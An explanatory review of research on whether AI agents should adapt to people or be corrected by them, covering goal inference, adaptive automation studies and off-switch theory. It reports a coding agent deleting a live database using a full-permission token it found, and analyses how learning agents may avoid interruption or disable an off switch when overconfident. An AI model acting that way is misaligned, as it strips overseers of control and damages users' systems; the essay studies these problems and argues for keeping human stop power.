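An agent built on a language model can keep a written description of what its partner seems to want. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes BALI, a cooking system that starts from a vague request, such as something sweet and healthy. At each step, a language model updates a one-sentence summary of what the person has asked for and done. It then lists the dishes they might be making and scores how well each one fits. The system can add and remove dishes as the person works, so its designers don't have to write the list in advance.

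For the flight booking, such an agent might begin with the note "wants a cheap round trip to Miami, probably from Philadelphia". If it can see the user looking for parking at the Phoenix airport, it could change the departure city in the note before its next search.

BALI can also ask a question if it is uncertain enough to justify interrupting. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which can be scaled from 0, when one goal is certain, to 1, when all are equally likely. The penalty for asking is highest just after a question and then falls, which keeps BALI from questioning people too often.

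In the soup example, the robot's uncertainty falls from 1 to 0.29 after the person takes three steps towards the onions. The person's first step towards the plates raises it back up to 0.62. If the threshold for asking is 0.5 at that moment, the robot would ask and find out about the change two steps sooner than by watching alone. It would still interrupt the person, but only once its observations had become hard to explain.

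Asking questions helped BALI a lot in simulations where it knew the 30 possible recipes and many ways to make them. When it asked an average of 1.2 questions, its last wrong guess came 9% of the way through the task, instead of 58%. When it had no list of recipes, asking about two questions reduced the robot's mistakes from 4.9 to 4.1 per task, or to 3.1 with a larger language model. Language models that chose actions directly, with no running estimate of the goal, made 11 to 13 mistakes.

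Ghose and colleagues also report that, without a list, asking questions moved the system's last wrong guess to 6–7% of the way through. That can't be true of its top guess, which was wrong in more than 20% of steps. They may have counted a guess as wrong only when the right dish wasn't among the system's top three.

The simulated people never changed their minds, so the simulations didn't test the situation in which written notes are most likely to cause trouble. Zhang and colleagues found that a withdrawn request can still influence a model that has the old conversation in its context. BALI is also slow. In trials with a physical robot, it took 12 to 14 seconds per step, and in that time a person might have fetched both the onions and the plates.

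### When both sides adapt

People also adjust to the agent, which can help or get in the way. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) reviews about 80 studies, most of them on such mutual adaptation. It quotes a definition of co-learning as a two-stage cycle in which the partners first adapt to the task and each other, then keep up what works by communicating about it.

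Without the second stage, the partners may chase each other. Suppose the person and the robot both go for the onions, notice the clash and switch to the plates. They now clash again, like two people who keep stepping the same way in a corridor. If each switches with probability *p* after a clash, the chance that exactly one of them does so is:

*2p(1 − p)*

When both switch 90% of the time, each round has only an 18% chance of resolving the clash, so it takes more than five rounds on average. When both switch half the time, it takes an average of two. If the person always switches and the robot never does, it takes one. An agent that reacts quickly can therefore be a worse partner for someone who also reacts quickly.

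An agent can reduce this problem by estimating how readily its partner adapts. Nikolaidis and colleagues' bounded-memory model, included in Kumar and colleagues' review, assumes that people consider only the last few steps and may switch to the robot's approach. The robot estimates the probability that a person will switch from how they respond when the two disagree. It can then guide an adaptable person towards a better approach and give way to a stubborn person. Nikolaidis and colleagues studied this with 69 people in a task where a person and a robot carry a table together.

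Mutual adaptation also complicates goal inference. A person may fetch the plates only because the robot has already taken the onions. If the robot infers that they prefer plates, it will leave the plates to them next time, and the two may settle into a routine that neither would have chosen. To avoid this, the robot has to estimate how likely the person's action was given what the robot had just done.

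In the flight booking, the user may start to correct the departure city just as the agent works out that it is wrong. If both edit the field, one may undo the other's change. The agent can guard against this by leaving alone any field the user has just touched and searching again from the city they enter.

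## Do teams do better with adaptive agents than with interventions?

Researchers can't yet answer this question because they have rarely tested the two approaches in one experiment. In the studies that come closest, team scores mostly differed little between conditions, but how people felt about the work often differed quite a lot. Research from aviation and industry on the older dispute between adaptive and adaptable automation adds some evidence.

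### Messages in a busy kitchen

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied both the agent's ability to adapt and people's ability to instruct it. Their 68 participants made burgers with an AI partner in a game based on Overcooked. Orders had time limits, and the two cooks could block each other in the narrow aisles. A burger earned 15 to 25 points, while a missed order or a wrong burger lost 10.

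The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. To adapt, it regularly reviewed the game so far and wrote a note on the person's habits, such as preparing the bread first. Each person played three games with this feature on and three with it off. The researchers divided people into four groups according to who could send messages. People sent their messages by clicking buttons, for example to tell the agent that the team needed beef.

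The table shows the average of each person's best score.

| Who could send messages | People | Adaptation off | Adaptation on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Agent only | 17 | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Person only | 17 | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 18 | 177.2 | 180.8 |

Teams that could exchange messages scored lowest, about 15 points below teams without messages, which scored highest. That gap equals the value of the burger worth the fewest points. Zhang and colleagues report that messaging had a statistically significant effect, and suggest that sending and reading messages distracted people from cooking.

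Sending messages can't have taken much time, because most people who could send them averaged fewer than one per game. They steered with the keyboard and had to reach for the mouse to send one. Reading messages is more likely to have distracted people, since most who received them said they were hard to pay attention to. But some also said the messages stopped them from repeating work the agent was already doing.

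People hardly ever intervened in the experiment, which suggests that they won't correct an agent in a fast task if they have to take a hand off the controls to do so. With so few interventions, the experiment doesn't show that intervening lowers a team's score.

Adaptation made no significant difference to the scores either, although it had raised the agent's average from 115.5 to 136 in earlier games with a simple program as its partner. People, unlike the program, may have compensated by adjusting to the less adaptive agent. They did feel that the adaptive agent understood them better, though the effect was modest.

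### An agent that decides when to ask

An agent can also adapt by changing how much it decides for itself. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) tested this with 50 people in a computer game set in an office. Each person worked with a robot to unpack deliveries of books and documents. Only the person could pick up the documents, and only the robot could fetch the labels for them. The team earned 5 points for each book or completed folder it shelved.

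Ten people worked with each of five versions of the robot, for three eight-minute games. Four versions each had one fixed response when the robot detected something more useful to do. The fifth switched between these responses. For example, it brought a label if it was confident about which colour the person needed, and otherwise asked. People could give any version a command at any time.

| Autonomy | What the robot did | Average score | Rated intelligence (1–5) |
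|---|---|---|---|
| None | Waited for a command | 206.0 | 2.1 |
| Low | Asked what to do | 197.4 | 2.1 |
| Moderate | Suggested an action and waited for approval | 203.3 | 2.6 |
| High | Acted, then told the person | 210.9 | 2.6 |
| Adaptive | Switched between these | 220.0 | 3.6 |

According to the paper's abstract, teams performed best with the adaptive robot. Those teams had the highest average score, but none of the differences in score were statistically significant. With so few people per version, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

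Teams with the adaptive robot accepted significantly more deliveries than teams with the three less autonomous versions, but so did teams with the high-autonomy robot. The improvement therefore probably came from letting the robot answer the doorbell by itself rather than from its ability to change its level of autonomy.

The low-autonomy robot asked for instructions about nine times a minute, and people responded to only 27% of its messages. They accepted 66% of the suggestions from the moderate version and 42% of those from the adaptive one. They were least interested in advice about their own work, responding only 15% of the time when the high-autonomy robot suggested that they do something else. Some of this advice was unnecessary. One person complained that the robot had asked them to answer the door when they were already on their way.

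Participants wanted the robot to learn their habits and fit in with them. One always dealt with the books first and thought the robot should have noticed. Participants preferred adaptation to interruption, but they were playing a game where mistakes mattered little. When the robot brought a label of the wrong colour, they usually found a way to use it. People may be happier to answer a question when a mistake would matter more, such as when an agent is about to buy the wrong ticket.

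### Hints and instructions

An agent that fits in with its partner's plan will do badly if the plan is bad. Nakahashi and Yamada (2021), in *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent*, studied this problem with a game in which a person and an agent chase two targets through a maze. They have to approach a target from both sides to catch it, and the one that looks easier may be able to escape down a side path. The agent can calculate which target to go for, but people find this hard to judge.

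After excluding three people who failed a check on whether they understood the game, Nakahashi and Yamada had results from 97 adults in Japan. Each played with three agents:

- **The supportive agent** worked out which target the person was chasing and helped to catch it.
- **The explicit agent** showed the person which target was best.
- **The implicit agent** gave a hint through its own movement. The shortest route to both targets ran through the middle of the maze, so the agent took a detour that revealed which target it was after.

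People caught the best target much more often with the explicit or implicit guidance agent than with the supportive agent. The rates for the two guidance agents did not differ significantly. People felt more in control with the implicit agent and found the explicit agent harder to work with. Nakahashi and Yamada think the extra information on the screen may have been a burden.

The supportive agent is the most similar to the adaptive agents in the previous section, because it infers its partner's goal and helps with it. Its poor results show that even an agent that infers the goal correctly may need a way to change its partner's mind. A hint can do this without an interruption, if the partner notices it.

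Hints worked well here partly because there were only two targets and the agent's route clearly pointed to one of them. In a flight booking, the agent could put cheaper Tuesday flights at the top of the list, but the user might not realise this was a suggestion to change the date. The study also concerns an agent guiding a person, so it can't show whether people should correct an agent with words or leave it to watch what they do.

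### Newer adaptive agents

More recent experiments show that some adaptive agents make better partners than others. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), 119 people played a cooperative game with an agent that estimates its partner's strategy and adjusts to it. Teams scored significantly higher with this agent than with either of two others. People also trusted it more than one of the two and found it smoother to work with. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports the same results and adds that the researchers limited all the agents to the speed of an average human player, so faster movement alone doesn't explain the new agent's higher scores.

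Each person in that experiment spent only four minutes with each agent. Longer contact may matter, because people also need time to adapt. In *NestRL* (2026), people played ten rounds of a cooking game with each of two agents, an older one and a new one designed for mutual adaptation. Both agents sometimes preferred a different recipe from the person's. Teams improved from round to round with the new agent but hardly at all with the older one. People also reported a lower workload with the new agent and rated it as more adaptive.

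The benefit of better adaptation also seems to depend on the task. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) tested an agent with one or two human partners. The agent tries to steer its team towards better ways of coordinating, and it did better than two other agents when the players had to coordinate closely and had trouble finding a good approach.

These experiments compare agents with other agents. None included a group that could stop and correct the weaker agent, so they can't show whether a better adaptive agent would help a team more than a few good corrections would.

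### Who should decide how much the machine does?

Engineers faced a version of this choice long before language models existed. An adaptive system changes its own role, while an adaptable one relies on the person to change it.

The case for adaptive automation is strongest when people can't act in time. Some US Air Force fighters have a system that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to the National Academies, the system is credited with saving several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent.

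For less extreme cases, the same report cites a 2021 review by Gloria Calhoun of studies comparing adaptable with adaptive automation. People generally performed better with adaptable automation, had a lower workload and preferred it, but Calhoun warned that there were few such studies. *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski, 2025) reports that researchers have published about ten times as much on adaptive automation as on adaptable automation.

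Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006), in *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, found the opposite in two experiments with simulated flight tasks. Participants had to watch for failures, manage resources and track a target, and only the tracking could switch between manual and automatic control.

In the first experiment, which had 40 participants, software used the brain waves of half of them to decide when to switch. It calculated how engaged each person was with this formula:

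*engagement = 20 × β / (α + θ)*

The Greek letters stand for the strength of brain waves in three frequency bands. Beta waves are the fastest of the three and tend to be stronger when people are alert. The software updated the result every two seconds.

Each of the other participants got the same sequence of switches as someone in the first half, regardless of their own brain waves. This tested whether timing the switches to suit the individual helps. Bailey and colleagues found that it made no significant difference to performance. Its one benefit was that people prone to complacency were more aware of what was going on.

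In the second experiment, half the participants switched on automatic tracking themselves, for ten seconds at a time, by pressing a button. For the other half, the automation again followed a sequence copied from another participant. The participants with the button managed resources worse and reported a higher workload, although both groups got the same amount of automation at the same times. Having to decide when to use it seems to have taken attention away from the other tasks.

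A comparison across the two experiments also favoured the adaptive system, which led to lower workload and better awareness of the instruments. But the button may have made adaptable automation look worse than it is, because someone who wanted a minute of automatic tracking had to press it six times. A switch that stayed on would have required much less attention. Similarly, telling a booking agent once to check before it pays is much less work than approving every step.

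Berretta and colleagues titled their paper as a reply to Calhoun's 2022 article, "Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation". They had 27 people assemble gearboxes with a robot arm. For one group, the robot changed its speed automatically depending on how close the person was. A second group set the speed with buttons, and a third worked with a robot whose speed never changed.

The group with the automatic robot worked fastest and reported more flow, the feeling of being absorbed in a task. The group with the buttons reported more autonomy but found the work more demanding. Both groups had a better experience than the group with the fixed speed. These results are tentative because the study had 27 people split into three groups. Berretta and colleagues conclude that the results don't consistently favour either approach.

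A third experiment, with 36 people running a simulated industrial process, found no clear difference in performance. People who controlled the automation themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident. People who used one adaptive version that changed the automation based on their performance reported more fatigue and anxiety. Perhaps they took each change as a sign that they were doing badly.

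Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* combined the results of studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably lowers workload and moderately improves performance. This is good evidence that adaptive automation can help, but it doesn't settle whether people would have done as well if they had controlled the automation themselves.

These studies suggest that making the decision takes effort but gives people a sense of control. Which matters more probably depends on how often they have to decide. Someone flying an aircraft and managing its fuel has little attention left for pressing a button, whereas choosing once before a task begins takes almost no effort.

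### Staying alert by taking over

If an agent adapts so well that its partner never has to step in, the partner may stop noticing when something goes wrong.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a simple remedy in a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. People had to keep a target on track and manage fuel while an automated system looked after the engine gauges, and they had to notice when that system failed.

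For the first 40 minutes, people in every group missed most of the failures. The system then gave one group manual control of the engine gauges for ten minutes. People in a second group got the same ten minutes only if they had been monitoring poorly. The automation stayed on for everyone else. After the gauges became automatic again, both groups that had taken over detected significantly more failures than before.

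The software started these handovers, not a person deciding to step in, but the benefit came from doing the work by hand, which people also do when they take over from an agent. This benefit appears later, when the automation fails, so experiments that measure only how well a team does while the agent is working would miss it and may make adaptation look better than it is.

The result also shows that people don't need to choose when a handover happens. A handover on a fixed schedule improved their monitoring, and nobody had to detect who was losing concentration. If an agent books travel every week, the user could occasionally do one search by hand to remind themselves what normal fares and dates look like. There would be little reason to do this for a single trip.

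### How fast should the agent work?

An agent can influence how much its human partner does by working faster or slower, without saying anything. If it handles every new item immediately, it leaves nothing for the person to do, but waiting a few seconds lets the person step in first.

Two studies differ on whether an agent's timing affects team performance. One combined computer models with a human experiment in a fast-changing task. The agent's timing affected people's role in the team and changed the system's performance by about 40% across the conditions tested. Harris, in *Variable Timing Effects on Performance and Behavior within Human-Machine Teams*, varied both the agent's timing and the rate at which new items appeared. The agent's timing had no significant effect on performance, but people's workload changed significantly.

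The 40% is the size of the change across different timings, and doesn't mean that an agent with variable timing would do 40% better than an ordinary one. The studies' results may differ because people could compensate better in some than in others. When a person has time to do what a slow agent leaves undone, the score stays the same and only their workload rises, but when they are already busy, the work doesn't get done and the score falls.

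In both studies, the agent's timing changed what people did, so developers could use timing to keep people involved without sending messages. But a user may not know why the agent has slowed down. If a booking agent pauses for five seconds before submitting a form, the user might see a chance to check the city, or might assume that the website is slow. A short label such as "searching from Philadelphia in 5 seconds" would make the purpose clear, though the label would itself be a message.

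### When people think their partner is an AI

All these comparisons assume that a team's results depend on what the agent does, but those results may also depend on what people believe about the agent. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) had teams of three steer a spacecraft through a series of rings in virtual reality. One member controlled left and right, another up and down, and the third controlled the speed.

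Ten teams consisted of three people who were new to the task. In another twelve, two newcomers worked with "Alice", which the researchers introduced as an advanced AI agent. Alice was actually an experimenter who was an expert at the task and spoke through a voice changer.

The teams with Alice passed through significantly fewer rings, even though an expert should have helped. With large rings, the gap was small and could have been due to chance. It became significant with smaller rings, which required better coordination. People who worked with Alice also talked less and pressed their controls more often, although the expert pressed the controls about as often as the newcomers in the same role. Qin and colleagues suggest that people were trying to make up for what they saw as the AI's shortcomings.

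People came to trust Alice more over three sessions, but their teams still did worse. The difference was significant in the second and third sessions but not in the first. Trust in an agent may therefore not be enough for people to coordinate well with it.

Belief may not be the only cause, because the two kinds of team differed in other ways:

- Qin and colleagues tested them in separate phases of the study, so they did not assign people to the two kinds of team at random.
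- The expert used an ordinary monitor, while everyone else wore a headset. This may have made it harder to judge distances and speed.
- The altered voice may have been distracting or hard to understand.

The voice and the drop in conversation can't fully explain why the teams with Alice did worse, since they also did worse in rounds where nobody was allowed to talk. In a cleaner test, researchers would keep the expert, the equipment and the voice the same, and tell half the teams that the third pilot was human.

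If belief does have this effect, it matters for both approaches. People who expect an AI to be clumsy may correct it unnecessarily, as the extra presses suggest. They may also make it harder for an adaptive agent to learn what they want, because it learns from their actions, which partly reflect their distrust. For example, a person who keeps changing the filters on a flight search to check up on the agent could easily mislead it about which flights they want.

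### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have compared well-timed interventions with strong adaptation on the same task. The kitchen study had the right design because it varied both, but it wasn't a fair test of either. People could send messages whenever they liked but sent hardly any, and the agent's ability to adapt didn't raise the score.

A better comparison would use one task and one underlying agent, with four groups. The first would get the basic agent, the second an adaptive version, the third the basic agent with interventions, and the fourth the adaptive agent with interventions. The fourth group is important because an adaptive agent can learn from corrections, so adaptation and intervention together could do better than either alone.

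The interventions would have to come at good moments. In the booking task, the agent could stop after it fills in the search form and let the user check the form. Another group could get the same number of stops at random moments, which would separate the value of good timing from the value of the information.

The task would also need mistakes that are hard to correct, since people in the office game could easily work around a wrong label. Some goals should change partway through, to test how quickly each approach responds. People should play long enough to get used to the agent, and then face a failure they have to notice, as in the flight simulation.

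The researchers would have to measure how much attention each team needs from people, as well as its score. Suppose a team with an adaptive agent books a trip in 20 minutes and the user never looks at the screen, while a team with interventions takes 15 minutes, including 3 minutes of the user's time. A user with other work to do might prefer the first team, even though it is slower.

Such an experiment would need many more participants than most of those above. Scores in the kitchen game typically had a standard deviation of about 25 points between people. Researchers would need about 100 people per group, or 400 for the four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups. Zhang and colleagues had 16 to 18 per group.

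## When must a person interrupt even an agent that adapts well?

An adaptive agent can correct itself only if its partner's behaviour shows that something is wrong while the agent can still fix it. In the flight booking, the agent must work out what the user's search for parking in Phoenix means before it pays. If it pays first, it will find out too late, however good it is at reading people.

### Actions that can't be undone

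On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car rental firms. Aquino (2026) interviewed the founder, Jer Crane, in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*. Crane had given the agent, made by Cursor and running on Claude Opus 4.6, a routine task in a test copy of the system. When the agent had a problem with its login details, it decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token, found one with full permissions in an unrelated file, and sent the command. The volume had the same name in the test and live systems.

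An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups in nine seconds. Crane was watching from his computer, then began to get texts because systems were going down. His post the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, explained that a single command had deleted both. Railway stored the backups on the same volume as the database and asked for no confirmation, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The disruption lasted 30 hours. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that PocketOS eventually got its data back, but in the meantime its customers had no reservation records.

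An agent that adapted better to Crane would probably have made the same mistake. People reveal what they want through their choices, and Crane had presumably never had to choose whether to keep his database. An agent that learns from takeovers would have needed an earlier deletion. Crane had also put explicit safety rules in the project's settings, but they weren't enough.

Nobody could have stopped the deletion once it had begun, so a person would have had to step in before the agent sent the command. Railway could have required someone to confirm the command. People often approve dangerous commands without reading them, as Anthropic's testers did, so adding other protections would be safer. Crane could have used a token that didn't allow deletion, and Railway could have kept deleted volumes for a week.

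A stop button is more useful when the damage builds up gradually. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it deleted them at a steady rate, a user who pressed stop after ten seconds would have lost about 4,800 files and saved the rest.

### What watching can't reveal

A person may also know something that doesn't affect what they do. Suppose the user is flying to Miami for a wedding, and the couple call to say they have moved it by a week. The user means to tell the agent later and goes back to writing an email. They would be writing the same email if the date hadn't changed, so by Bayes' rule the agent's estimate of the right date stays the same, however long it watches. Even an agent that asks questions when it is uncertain won't ask about the date, because it has no reason to doubt it.

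*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that even an agent that knew exactly what a person wanted could still need an off switch, because it might lack a fact that the person has and so choose something the person knows to be disastrous.

When someone changes their goal, their behaviour usually reveals it eventually, but the agent may be slow to notice, as the soup robot was. Whether the person has to speak up depends on what the agent will do in the meantime. Suppose a user booking a flight decides to go to Orlando instead. If the agent needs five more clues to notice but is two steps from paying, the user has to tell it. If the agent is only comparing fares, the delay just wastes a few searches.

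Mistakes that an agent copies from its user are harder to catch. Suppose the user always books the cheapest fare and then pays extra for a suitcase at the airport. An agent that learns from these bookings will keep choosing the same kind of fare. It can't tell from the bookings whether the user prefers a low fare or has overlooked the fee. Similarly, Nakahashi and Yamada's supportive agent correctly worked out which target its partner was chasing and helped chase it, even though it was the wrong target.

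The user is also unlikely to correct this mistake, because the agent's choice looks normal to them. Someone else may have to step in, such as a colleague who handles expenses and sees each trip's total cost. The user might notice the mistake if the agent showed the price with a suitcase included.

### Agents that learn from being stopped

An agent that learns from experience may learn to avoid interruptions, because they are part of that experience. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for the more important job of carrying a box in from outside. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot earns nothing.

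Working outside now earns the robot an average of 0.5 points, ignoring the time it takes to go out. That is less than it earns for sorting boxes, so it learns to stay indoors. Nobody wanted this. The person shut the robot down because of the rain, not because carrying boxes was a mistake. A more capable robot might learn to disable the off switch instead.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, it eventually learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. More exactly, the value of its learned behaviour must approach that of the best behaviour in a world without interruptions, whichever situations people interrupt it in and whatever they make it do during the interruption.

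They tested two standard learning algorithms against this definition. Both algorithms estimate how good an action is by adding its immediate reward to the value of what comes next, but they calculate that value differently:

*Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action*

*Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken*

Here γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose the robot goes outside and a person shuts it down. Q-learning still bases the value of being outside on the best action available there, which is carrying a box for 1 point, so the robot keeps going out. Sarsa counts the shutdown as the robot's next action, so over time it assigns being outside a value of about 0.5, and the robot stays in.

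Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible but Sarsa isn't. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too, and they call the changed version Safe Sarsa. After an interruption, it updates its estimate using an action the robot might have chosen itself instead of the one the person forced on it.

The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which it can't do if people always stop it in the same place. The off switch must therefore sometimes fail early in training. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance of failure is 1/ln(*t*) at step *t*, which is 14% at the thousandth step and 7% at the millionth. Designers can scale these chances down, but this presumably slows learning. An off switch that sometimes fails may be acceptable in a simulation, but not for a robot working near people.

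Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers train language models mostly with such methods, so these proofs don't cover the booking agent.

The booking agent could learn to avoid the stop button through training on many sessions, but not during a single trip, because its model doesn't change while it works. Suppose a developer rewards the agent for each completed booking and gives it nothing if the user stops it. An agent that submits the form before the user has time to read it will complete more bookings, so training will favour submitting early, although the developer never intended this. Orseau and Armstrong warn that simply deleting the interrupted sessions is likely to introduce its own bias.

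Ignoring interruptions can also be a mistake. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have specified the right reward, so the agent can learn nothing about what it should do from being interrupted. That holds in the rain example. But a user who stops the agent because it typed "Philadelphia" is telling it something about the task, and the methods in *MILE* and *Q-OIL* depend on learning from such corrections. Ideally, an agent would learn about the person's goal from a correction without learning to prevent future ones.

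### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when an agent would have a reason to let a person stop it. In their game, a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or tell the person its plan and wait for them to allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure whether the action is good for them.

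Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the robot waits for a person who always allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always decides correctly, waiting for the person's decision is never worse for the robot than its other options. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Such a robot has no reason to disable its off switch, because the person presses it only when the robot should stop.

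Real people make mistakes. If the person judges wrongly at a rate *e*, they allow a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*:

*value of waiting = 7 × (1 − e) − 6 × e = 7 − 13e*

With an error rate of 20%, waiting is worth 4.4, still much better than acting. Above 6/13, or about 46%, waiting is worth less than 1, so the robot does better by acting at once.

The limit depends heavily on the robot's confidence. In the table, the two outcomes stay the same and only the probability that the action is good changes.

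| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 46% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 18% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A robot that is 99% sure has a reason to bypass anyone who is wrong more than about one time in fifty, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model. If people are imperfect judges, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

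Designers can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible. A booking agent that doubted everything would ask about every click, leaving the user no better off than booking the flight alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. They also found that the value lost by making a robot more willing to wait grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

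In the game, an adaptive agent usually becomes more confident as it watches its partner, so it has less reason to wait for them. If it has copied their mistakes, this confidence is misplaced. The proof doesn't fully cover adaptive agents, because it assumes that the robot can learn about the person's goal only from whether they press the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

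Using one error rate for good and bad actions is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but Anthropic's testers usually missed even a clearly dangerous command. A poor reviewer can still be worth waiting for. Suppose a reviewer allows 97% of good actions and 86% of bad ones, roughly the approval rates Anthropic reported for ordinary requests and for the dangerous command. Waiting for the reviewer is worth 7 × 0.97 − 6 × 0.86, or about 1.6. That is better than acting at once, because the reviewer rarely blocks a good action. But the gain is small enough that the reviewer's time could cancel it out.

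### Should people keep a switch they may misuse?

Taken literally, the calculation permits an agent to overrule people who are often wrong. This is sometimes reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give its passenger an off switch. But a parent or a remote operator could still have one. The example supports choosing carefully who can stop an agent more strongly than it supports letting the agent decide that nobody can.

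A more general reply is that the agent does this calculation with its own estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose the person's judgement is no better than a coin toss, and the agent estimates a 0.7 probability that the action is good. By that estimate, acting is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.5, so letting the person decide loses 0.5. But if the true probability is 0.3, acting is worth −11 and waiting −5.5, because even a random judge blocks half of the bad actions. The person's power to stop the agent is worth keeping if there is more than about an 8% chance that the agent's estimate is this far off.

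A well-designed robot would allow for this possibility, lower its confidence, and choose to wait. But people need the switch most when the design has failed, and they can't rely on a faulty robot to notice that its estimates are bad. They also can't rely on it to notice that it has misjudged how often people make mistakes, because an agent that has wrongly concluded that its user is incompetent will treat each objection as further evidence of incompetence.

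People will still sometimes stop an agent that was right, and an attacker who gained control of the switch could use it to cause damage. But keeping the power to stop an agent takes much less effort than approving each of its actions, as the person does in the game. A user can ignore a stop button for hours, whereas an agent that waits for approval makes no progress until the user answers. It therefore makes sense to keep the button available throughout and require approval only for actions that can't be undone.

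### Microsoft's position on stopping a model mid-task

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models in September 2026 and invited public comment. The draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The company intends it to guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

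A code like this helps only if the models follow it. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, published a month later, Microsoft's chief executive Nadella (2026) argued for controls that don't depend on the model's cooperation. He thinks companies should treat a model like any powerful insider, who might make a mistake or come under an attacker's control. He wants an authorised person to "always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task", and he wants the controls on what a model can do to sit outside it.

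Containment avoids the question in the off-switch game, since a robot's reasons for disabling its switch don't matter if it can't reach the switch. It also doesn't rely on the agent's estimate of how often people are wrong. But it works only if the barrier holds, and Nadella accepts that more advanced models will need more advanced containment. Microsoft sells software for managing AI inside companies, so it has a commercial interest in this approach.

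An emergency brake would not have saved Crane's database, because nine seconds is too short for someone to notice the problem, understand it and react. Another of Nadella's principles, that organisations should determine for themselves what a model can access and do, fits that case better. Under such a rule, the agent could not have used a token that allowed it to delete the live database.

Even when a user can stop an agent at any time, some moments are safer than others. Suppose a user asks an agent to exchange an old ticket to Miami. If they press stop after the agent has cancelled the old ticket but before it has bought the new one, they have no flight. Under Orseau and Armstrong's definition, an interruption can make the agent do something other than freeze. Their example is a robot that steps away from a cliff. A booking agent could likewise show the user that the exchange is half finished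 and offer to complete it or, if the airline allows, restore the old ticket.

Planned stops are easier to make safe. Orseau and Armstrong describe an agent that people shut down at two o'clock every morning. The agent should accept the shutdown and prepare for it, for example by not starting an exchange at 1:59. They note that this case may need a completely different solution from safe interruptibility, under which the agent learns to act as if no interruption were coming.
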